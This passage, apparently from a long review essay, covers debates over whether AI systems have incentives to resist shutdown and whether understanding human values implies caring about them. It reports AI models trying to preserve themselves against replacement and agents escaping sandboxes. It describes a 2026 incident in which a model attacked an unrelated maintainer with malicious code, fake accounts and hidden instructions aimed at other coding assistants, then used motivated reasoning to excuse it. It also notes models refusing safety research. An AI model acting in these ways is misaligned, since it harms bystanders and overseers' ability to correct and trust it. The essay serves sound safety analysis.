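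The result depends on how often the robot thinks people are right to switch it off. If it came to believe that 19 out of 20 shutdowns were mistakes, disabling the switch would be worth 0.9625, and the robot would disable it. A designer who uses this approach doesn't have to list every loophole, but must make sure the machine keeps trusting the judgment of the people who control the switch.

Bengio liked Russell's approach. He spent most of the thread pressing LeCun to answer Russell and then summarising both sides. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept a 0.1% chance of losing everything. He also worried that people might release a dangerous AI out of greed or stupidity, and that good safeguards elsewhere would not help. His last comment was the best reply to LeCun's plan to correct mistakes as they appear: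 as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

### "Too smart to make mistakes"

The argument soon reached the press. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) relied on Pace's copy, listed LeCun's five main replies and equated the coffee robot with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

Many LessWrong readers were exasperated. One complained about participants who reasoned by analogy. Another thought LeCun's side was making a sophisticated version of the claim that humans are too smart to make mistakes. A third praised Bengio as a moderator and blamed Russell for early jibes that could easily have wrecked the discussion. Someone also worried that readers were sneering at outsiders instead of explaining what was wrong with their arguments, a reasonable concern for a forum that hoped to attract people like LeCun.

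When the site later reviewed its best posts of 2019, one reader commenting under Pace's copy valued the thread for showing that the sceptics believed an AI's values would be easy to get right and other controls would cover any gaps. After reading it, this reader expected most trouble to come from subtle failures, because people would notice obvious ones. Another reader thought the thread didn't work well on its own but might show why the field could not agree about safety.

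Alex Turner argued against including it. He thought few people had changed their minds and that newcomers might come away more confused. He also thought nobody had noticed that the argument depended on the machine's environment and on which objectives it might have. One has to specify both before asking how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or, as a separate question, how likely training is to produce a machine that seeks power.

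His criticism explains much of the quarrel. Russell was right about the one environment and one objective he described. Zador added people who fight back to the environment, and LeCun added a penalty to the objective. Both then wrote as if they had refuted Russell, while Russell wrote as if his toy example settled what real engineers would build.

### Counting the ways to stay on

Turner had spent that summer trying to prove that power is useful for most goals, and was frustrated that the thread appeared before he had finished. Turner, Smith and colleagues published the main result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They proved that if an environment has certain symmetries, the best plan for most objectives tends to keep options open and gain power over the environment. One co-author, Rohin Shah, had denied that coherence theorems alone imply dangerous goals.

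Suppose a machine can switch itself off now, or stay on and finish in one of three places: a library, a beach or a factory. Its objective depends only on which ending it reaches. If someone assigns values to the four endings at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the machine should stay on in three cases out of four. With 99 endings that require staying on, it should do so in 99 cases out of 100. The argument also works without random values. For each objective that makes switching off the best ending, swapping the value of "off" with that of the library, the beach or the factory gives three objectives that favour staying on.

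The theorem supports Russell's claim that a machine can have a reason to survive without an instinct to survive. It doesn't refute LeCun, since engineers don't pick objectives at random. Turner thought the article made one good point, that people choose an AI's objective and need not choose one that rewards seeking power. The argument about scheming AIs also relies on counting objectives and has the same weakness.

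Turner has since become one of the harsher critics of his own work. His first version claimed a broader connection between power and optimal behaviour. In his *2019 Review Rewrite* (2020), he admitted that the relationship "just isn't true in general" and gave conditions under which it holds. In May 2023 he added a note to the original post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), calling its narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". By then he thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. The theorem describes a machine that has found the best possible plan for its reward function, and real training may not produce such a machine. He also told a critic who had warned him about this that he had made a serious error by not listening.

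A follow-up paper dropped the assumption of perfect plans and covered a wider range of ways to make decisions. Turner later argued that even this kind of reasoning needs a theory of the AI's psychology, because the plan a machine picks depends on how it thinks as well as on which plans would work in the world. In the coffee example, the robot would prefer 0.99 to 0.95 only if it considered the switch.

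### Leaky sandboxes

By 2026 LeCun and Bengio were drawing opposite conclusions from real incidents instead of arguing about hypothetical robots. AI agents had broken out of test environments, and in July OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

LeCun's view had hardly changed. He blamed the incidents on the people who set up the systems in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, quotes him saying that the agents "are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

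He may be right about the sandboxes, but this explanation undermines his 2019 argument that anyone competent enough to build a very powerful machine would also be competent enough to include safeguards. He was now saying that some of the world's leading labs had built capable agents with bad safeguards. An agent that completes its task by means its makers would have forbidden is also close to what Russell warned about.

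Bengio had changed much more. In 2019 he wrote that such machines were "not for tomorrow" and that he wasn't afraid of the research problems. He attributes his change of mind to ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says it made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. In September 2026 he made Russell's old argument himself in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Nobody gives an AI the goal of survival, he wrote, but staying in operation and gaining control are "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". He suggested this might explain why some models have acted to preserve themselves after learning that a new version would replace them.

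His second explanation was that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive and control their circumstances. This fits LeCun and Zador's claim that a machine would have no survival instinct unless somebody built one in, because training on human text might build one in unintentionally. A model that resists replacement could therefore be reasoning like the coffee robot or imitating characters it has read about, and its behaviour alone may not show which. Better training text might remove an imitated fear of death, but it would not remove the coffee robot's reason to avoid being switched off. The break-ins are even weaker evidence about resistance to shutdown, because the agents were mostly cheating on tasks, not preventing a shutdown.

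Bengio and LeCun also want to build different things. In 2019 LeCun wanted autonomous machines with objectives that their handlers could adjust through training. Bengio now proposes Scientist AI, which would explain the world and monitor other systems without being an agent itself. He told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" about AI three years earlier but had become very confident that people could build systems without hidden goals. A system with no goals of its own would have no reason to resist being switched off. Karnofsky made a similar case for tools in 2012, but companies built agents anyway, so Bengio has to persuade companies as well as solve the technical problem.

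### An "incoherent" idea?

The Hugging Face attack also led to new criticism of the theory. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on LessWrong on 23 October, Arepo (2026) objected that people in AI safety were still using the idea to explain events it had never clearly predicted. Arepo, who writes under a pseudonym and disclaims any expertise, had recently spent 200 to 300 hours studying the field. Arepo argued that the definition is so unclear that the idea may never have made a meaningful prediction, and that its record is poor even on the most charitable reading. Arepo also warned that relying too heavily on such scenarios could do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic feeling.

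The claim that any goal gives a machine reason to resist being switched off is too strong. Russell's example is coherent, and anyone can check the sums. But phrases such as "almost any goal" are vague because they leave out how the goals are selected, what else the machine can do and how well it plans. Arepo also takes the thesis to be that what is best for an arbitrary agent will probably not leave humans in control. Bostrom made the much weaker claim that different goals often call for the same means. A robot that has a reason to protect its off switch can still have a stronger reason to leave it unprotected.

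Arepo opens with a line from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose own work is more precise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. Both are relevant to the coffee robot, which can't be sure of getting coffee if someone else can switch it off or reprogram it to want tea. But a bias only makes a choice more likely across many possible sets of desires. Predicting what a particular AI agent will do still requires finding out what it wants and what it would lose by resisting. Arepo would like to replace instrumental convergence with a framework that starts from such evidence, but has so far only hinted at what it would look like.

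## What language models changed in the argument over understanding and caring

When Loosemore and Bensinger argued over whether a superintelligence would care what its makers meant, no machine understood English well enough to test the question. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, people could ask a model how to rescue someone's mother from a burning building and get an answer that didn't involve blowing up the gas main. LessWrong users soon argued over whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues had led people to expect otherwise, and what to conclude if they had.

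### Barnett's claim

Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI, argued against MIRI's writers in October 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023). He granted that MIRI had never expected AIs to be unable to understand human values. His criticism concerned what MIRI's writers called the value identification problem, the task of producing a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and that a machine could use as its goal.

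An AI that only understands human values doesn't supply such a function, because it might lie about them or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 answers when asked. Barnett thought its moral judgements were approaching those of an average person, and that it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. MIRI's writers had implied that this part of the problem would be hard, so he thought Yudkowsky, Bensinger and MIRI's longtime head, Nate Soares, should now consider alignment easier than before. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the problem was solved.

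Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's model of the world, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared better understanding to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need them, but they would bring it no closer to working. Soares had already written that "the hard bit is in making it care", and that he didn't particularly recall anyone arguing that an AI would find humanity completely foreign.

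Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If machines learned English only just before they could take over, nobody would have time to use the machines' understanding to specify a goal. Barnett guessed that this was partly why MIRI had thought specifying goals would be so hard.

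### Obedience that both sides expected

Barnett complained that these conversations kept returning to the same point. He would say that language models do what people intend, and the other person would reply that he had confused understanding with caring. He insisted that he was talking about behaviour.

One critic gave Barnett a better answer, drawn from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In one of the book's scenarios, driverless vehicles have fewer accidents as they get smarter, the public concludes that smarter AI is safer, and a laboratory's new AI passes every test before turning on its makers. If this story is right, weak AIs should behave well. Barnett replied that the AI in the story was only pretending, and that he saw no sign of GPT-4 doing so. The critic pointed to another possibility in the same book, an AI that sincerely tries to make its sponsor happy and, once it is able to, does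 so by putting electrodes in his brain. Barnett accepted that something like this was plausible.

How much obedient language models should change someone's mind about alignment depends on what the old theory predicted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that if it is easy, early language models have a 95% chance of being obedient. If the "hard" theory predicts that early AIs will take instructions absurdly literally, the chance of obedience under it might be only 30%, and seeing obedient models should raise the reader's confidence in "easy" from 50% to 76%. If the "hard" theory is Bostrom's and the chance of obedience under it is 80%, that confidence should rise only to 54%.

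The critic also argued that the models of the time were barely agents and hadn't learned to pursue long-term goals, so they weren't the machines Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about. Barnett agreed that they were only slightly agentic. He predicted that over the next few years, systems built with 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power would be much more agentic but about as corrigible as those models, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down. The critic thought current methods probably wouldn't work on such agents, but doubted that the two could find a bet that would be settled before a disaster.

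The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their dispute suggested. The critic thought it good news that AI had acquired general knowledge before agency, because researchers could study it in the meantime and use weaker models to monitor stronger ones. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 50%, partly because he now expected powerful AI sooner than he previously had.

### What the old texts contain

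Barnett supported his history with quotations from Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2016 paper and a 2017 talk by Soares, MIRI's technical agenda, and a page on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily.

| Text | On specifying the goal | On making the AI pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's post, 2013 | Programmers write the goal before they fully understand human values | The superintelligence comes to understand those values but keeps the goal it has |
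| Soares's paper, 2016 | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task" | Not covered in the quoted passage |
| MIRI's agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's full intentions is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks | Working out the intended goal is not enough, because the system must also be built to pursue it |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room because its goal leaves out other things he cares about | The part that maximises must be "correctly hooked up" to the goal |
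| Arbital page | By 2017 no formal proposal for a function that would arrive at people's true values had survived criticism | A function that gave the true value of any state of the universe would probably solve "the whole problem" |

These passages contradict the crudest version of the history, in which MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. The agenda even uses the same contraception example as the LessWrong commenters. But the passages also show that making an AI care was not the only difficulty MIRI raised. Soares said in his talk that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for the AI to learn values and connecting the result to its choices.

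Barnett's quotations from 2016 and 2017 don't show how the writers divided the difficulty between understanding and caring. Soares later recalled that he had "long said" most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at, but the quotations neither confirm nor contradict those proportions.

The agenda also supports Barnett less than its phrase "implausible if not impossible" suggests. It goes on to say that nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a system can learn to recognise them from examples, and that systems might learn human values in the same way. GPT-4's success is therefore strong evidence against anyone who thought programmers would have to write the goal by hand, but weaker evidence against MIRI, which had recommended that systems learn values and worried about what they would learn.

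When LessWrong later reviewed its best posts of 2023, one reader gave a summary that fits the texts better than either side's. The reader wrote that in 2007 "we" thought it would be impossible to extract even approximate human values safely into a convenient format. A superintelligence could do it, but it would kill everyone first. By 2023, the reader wrote, a language model had done it without killing anyone. "Impossible" is a little strong, given the agenda's discussion of learning, but "safely" is a qualification that both sides' slogans omit.

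In a May 2024 note on "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky denied that the essay was a parable about AI, which the same reader found implausible. The Outcome Pump has no mind, but readers could reasonably take the essay's safe and unsafe genies for intelligent machines. Another commenter argued that someone who read the old posts in 2024 has a better idea of what they contained than someone who read them in 2008, even if that person wrote them. This is a good rule for settling what a text says, but it is less useful for settling what its author believed, because people often leave out what they consider obvious.

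### How good the judge must be

Barnett wanted to use a language model's answers as an adequate "human value function". By "adequate" he meant about as good as an ordinary person. He had some support for this standard. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is about capturing "all the judgments you would make", which are the judgments of an ordinary brain, and Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that he wasn't asking for perfect values, only for an AI that would almost certainly not kill everyone.

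But Barnett had defined the problem as specifying a function that a machine could safely optimise, which is a harder test than agreeing with people about ordinary cases. Suppose a language model judges plans and wrongly approves one terrible plan in 1,000. If its errors are independent, a machine that prefers terrible plans and submits 5,000 of them has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one approved. One commenter made the point with a joke in which a language model is told to approve of good things, and a smarter AI maximises its approval by converting the Earth into a Reddit username that had made earlier models behave erratically.

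An ordinary person would also fail this test, since a clever enough adviser could persuade anyone to approve a bad plan. A judge as good as a person can be adequate for an AI that proposes a few sensible plans, but not for one that searches for the judge's mistakes. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's argument about smiley faces had raised the same problem, though GPT-4 was a far better judge than either of them had in mind in 2006.

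Another commenter doubted that GPT-4's judgements would hold up in strange futures, and recalled Yudkowsky's example of a mind with every human value except boredom, which replays a single perfect experience forever. Barnett considered this moving the goalposts, because hardly any human could design a utopia either. He argued that an AI with common-sense morality wouldn't try to build one at once, but would avoid anything drastic and irreversible and work out with people what they wanted. This is a good answer to the worry about utopia, but only if the AI acts on common-sense morality as well as being able to recite it.

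### Did the genie disobey?

Barnett also disputed how people were using Bensinger's title. MIRI's defenders cited "The genie knows, but doesn't care" as if it were about an AI that receives the right goal and ignores it. Barnett read Bensinger as warning instead about an AI that cares too much about the function its programmers wrote and maximises it exactly, regardless of what they intended.

A commenter replied that in that case the title was misleading, and that "doesn't" should have been "might not". The commenter also said the argument didn't apply to language models because it assumed a handwritten utility function. In the commenter's view, the post drew a conclusion about what was likely from an argument about what was possible, and people were still arguing over what it meant because it had always been unclear.

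The text supports Barnett, since Bensinger wrote about "the seed's utility function" and about a programmer whose imperfect understanding remains the cause of everything the superintelligence does. The commenter is right that nobody writes such a function for a language model. One can adapt the argument by replacing the code with training, so that the model pursues whatever goals training leaves it with, regardless of what it knows about its makers' wishes. But the adapted argument needs evidence that the 2013 version did not, because a programmer can read code but has to discover a trained model's goals by experiment.

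A year later, Barnett wrote that he stood by his argument but had been careless with his language. He restated the argument without mentioning MIRI, writing that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected AIs to rigidly pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models don't behave like that. Another reviewer called the original post "extremely important but not well executed" and partly blamed its confrontational tone for the lack of progress in the comments.

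### The book and Carlsmith's reply

In 2025, MIRI's writers based their case mainly on training. Their August essay, "The Problem", argued that developers had no reliable way to make a superintelligence care deeply and lastingly about anything worthwhile. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they wrote that companies grow AIs rather than crafting them. One chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

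Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compared AI training with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweetness. Those people eventually invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. People drink diet cola even though they know what sugar is for. Yudkowsky and Soares expected an AI's wants to be related to its training in a similarly complicated way, and therefore that a superintelligence that got everything it wanted would have no use for humans.

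This is the unchosen-goal version of the paperclip example, and GPT-4's good behavior is little evidence against it. How well a model can describe human values doesn't matter if training has given it different ones. One weakness in the comparison with evolution is that AI companies can, though imperfectly, tell a model what they want from it, look for early signs of trouble and change their methods, while evolution could do none of these.

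The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticised the book's reasoning in a November 2025 essay, "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?" (He announced the same month that he was joining Anthropic.) He accepted that current methods might give AIs rather alien motives, but denied that this would doom everyone. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares were asking whether an AI's values would be good enough if it had unlimited power to act on them. He argued that safety requires only that the AI follow instructions and refuse to seize power in the situations it actually encounters.

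An AI could meet that standard for odd reasons, just as a shopkeeper can be honest because he likes tidy accounts. Yudkowsky once argued that an AI pursuing a slightly altered version of an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would produce far less of value. Even if he was right, the argument matters less for an AI that isn't trying to remake the world.

Carlsmith had acknowledged the main difficulty with his approach a few months earlier. The most important situations are those in which an AI really could seize power, and nobody can safely test a model by putting it in one. Developers have to hope that good behaviour in safer situations will carry over to these. By 2026 there was some evidence about how well good behaviour carries over from conversations to long tasks.

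### A maintainer who was real

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

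In the worst run, it tried to get in through an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

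The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing safeguards. Those facts explain why the model was able to attack strangers, but not why it tried to.

One possible explanation was that the model had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, since it called its targets "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated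 the internet's responses, or asked it about its target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote in most samples that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its attack rate didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued to attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary that read DO NOT ATTACK, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

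Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a later model. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

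### Knowing without using it

The models' behavior looks very much like that of a genie that knows and doesn't care, but their written reasoning seems a less clear match. Depending on the model, they mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. When they did consider it, they often found reasons to dismiss it. Mythos 5, for example, concluded that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although human programmers who use the assistant have such files too.

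Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They admit their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

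A person who knows that a payment is a bribe can likewise find reasons to call it a fee. Loosemore had thought that a machine this muddled would never become dangerous. Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence, but it carried out a fairly sophisticated attack despite being muddled in this way.

The results are also a problem for Barnett's idea of using a model's answers as a value function. Before the researchers added anything to the situation, Mythos 5 often gave the wrong answer about the maintainer, and it did so more often the longer it had been working. A second model with no task to finish might be a better judge.

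### How often models attack

The researchers then generated 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how common such behaviour was. In each exercise, earlier attempts had failed and an outsider offered a tempting way in.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
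| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but OpenAI's got worse with each release, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported in September. GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because, when GPT-5.5 gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

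XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether the improvement in Anthropic's models came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment in 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have acted on the assumption that nobody could get hurt.

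These exercises were designed to tempt the models, so they are little evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them from the company's own tests and training. The search found four break-ins at real organisations, all of which the company already knew about, and nothing else as serious. That is about one break-in per 120 million transcripts, or one per 2.3 million if we count only the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access. But most tasks presumably gave the model no reason to break into anything.

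In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would disobey more subtly, by sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused to take part in safety research. The user doesn't want a refusal either, but can at least see when it happens.

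### What each side can claim

Barnett can fairly claim that the literal-minded genie was a poor guide to these models. Mythos 5 was not carrying out a badly worded request to the letter, and it could often describe what was wrong with its plan. A plain prohibition also stopped it in 22 of 25 cases, even though the researchers had put the prohibition in a summary rather than in the user's instructions. His forecast that more agentic models would stay about as corrigible has held up less well. Mythos 5 ignored limits but did not resist correction or shutdown, so the incident doesn't refute him directly. But GPT-4's good behaviour in conversation was a worse guide to how agents would behave on long tasks than he expected.

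MIRI's side can claim that a model's ability to give the right answer is weak evidence that the model will act on that answer. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training models to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which is the kind of failure that Yudkowsky and Soares had warned about. The evidence doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's further claim that training leaves AIs with goals that have no place for people. As far as anyone can tell, Mythos 5's goal was to finish the job its users had given it, and it pursued that goal too hard. That is closer to the cheating on tests that reinforcement learning encourages than to a hidden goal of making squiggles.

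Evidence from the newest Claude models does not yet favor either side. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but a model would behave that way whether it respected bystanders or had guessed that someone was checking.

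## Which arguments changed people's minds

A few participants changed their minds in public. Hibbard admitted an error, Turner later criticised his own theorem, and Karnofsky came to advocate work he had once doubted. These cases are a poor guide to how persuasive an argument usually is, because people who are not persuaded seldom say so.

Since 2016, researchers have presented arguments about AI goals to larger groups, including AI experts, members of the American public and the audience at a book talk. Some of these studies measured only whether people agreed with an argument, and they may have already agreed before hearing it. In other studies, researchers asked the same questions before and after people heard the argument.

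### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and added five on recommendation. About two-thirds worked only at universities, and PhD students were the largest group.

Gates put two arguments to them, illustrating both with an AI chief executive whose owners ask it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The first argument was that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such a system would have a reason to avoid being shut down, like Russell's coffee robot. In Gates's example, the AI needs people's approval for its plans, so it writes them a one-page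 memo that leaves out some of the information.

Fifty-five researchers called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 called the second valid. These totals overstate acceptance because they include everyone who ever said "valid", even those who also said "invalid". Fifty-eight people called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 gave both answers. At least 15 gave both answers about the second.

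Researchers who objected to the first argument often thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing. Others pointed out that people have badly aligned goals too, or that an AI could be safe without being perfectly aligned. The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would give an AI an objective that made it resist shutdown, and that people or other AIs would supervise it. LeCun had made both points on Facebook in 2019, and the interviews suggest that many of his colleagues agreed.

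Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. Of those asked, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the best evidence that discussing these arguments can still influence experts months later. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it cannot explain these effects.

The researchers judged for themselves whether the interviews had a lasting effect on them, and some may have wanted to be polite. Gates had no comparison group that talked about something else for an hour. The interviews also covered when advanced AI might arrive, so a lasting effect could concern something other than AI goals. Of the 30 researchers who said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, nine also estimated when it might.

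During the interviews, 24 of the 58 researchers Gates asked (41%) said they had changed their minds about something. The share would probably be lower for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds.

### Getting exactly what you ask for

Larger surveys have measured reactions to a similar argument by Stuart Russell, that a very capable AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports AI researchers' reactions from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports reactions from 2023. Respondents read a version of the argument and then rated the problem it describes.

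In the first survey, 33% thought the problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. By 2023 the share was 57%, and 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But in 2016, 63% considered it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field, and only about 8% considered it more valuable. In 2023, respondents still didn't generally rate it above other problems.

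Russell had published his argument in 2014, so a better argument can't explain the rise. More likely causes are AI progress between the surveys and differences in who answered. Only 15% of those invited in 2023 took part.

The 2023 respondents accepted some parts of the usual story about AI goals more readily than others. 82% thought at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Of the 11 traits in the question, only "take actions to attain power" got a median answer below an even chance. Gates's interviewees had accepted the argument about shutdown as often as the one about goals, but Gates had asked whether an AI would have an incentive to resist shutdown, not whether any real system was likely to resist.

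### Five minutes' reading

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether reading an argument changes experts' views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

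Each person read one of four passages, which the survey software assigned at random:

- "Myths and Moonshine", in which Russell summarises his fears about AI goals
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which served as the control because it didn't mention existential risk

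Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and people who had read very different passages responded similarly. One reader objected to predictions based on trends, saying that if they worked, he would be very rich from the stock market.

Only 87 people continued past the passages, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. His experiment is reasonable evidence that a few minutes' reading doesn't convert many experts, but it didn't test the effects of a book or a year of arguing online.

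Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew the term better were less inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

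That link is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study, so they were likely to be both worried and familiar with the vocabulary. His experiment tested more directly whether exposure to the arguments reduces scepticism, and it gave no clear evidence that it does.

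Many of these experts were already partly persuaded. Before reading anything, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the abstract), but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample held both views. An expert can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

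### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, tried a similar experiment on the American public in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 people in total, with 500 in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. One of the 11 was a control, an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

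In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts attributed this to the counterarguments printed under each argument. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, excluding the music argument.

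In the first poll, 21 of the 40 people moved down and 7 moved up. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. In the largest poll, roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The downward movement in the first poll is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the upward movement in the largest, despite the smaller sample.

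The way people entered their estimates also affected their answers. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything. The buttons included options for risks under 1% and from 1% to 5%, which the pollsters suspected made low answers seem more acceptable.

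The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control: people with conflicting aims, catastrophic tools, and change that is too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, including one about competent AIs with the wrong goals, which is the closest to the debates on SL4 and LessWrong. The argument from expert opinion came last. It included experts' estimate of about a 5% chance of human extinction. One commenter suggested that this figure had lowered people's own estimates, which is plausible because their average was 24%.

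Little of this ranking is reliable. With 500 people and 11 arguments, each argument had about 45 readers. At the average rates, nine readers would raise their estimates and seven would lower them, so an argument could move several places if two or three people answered differently.

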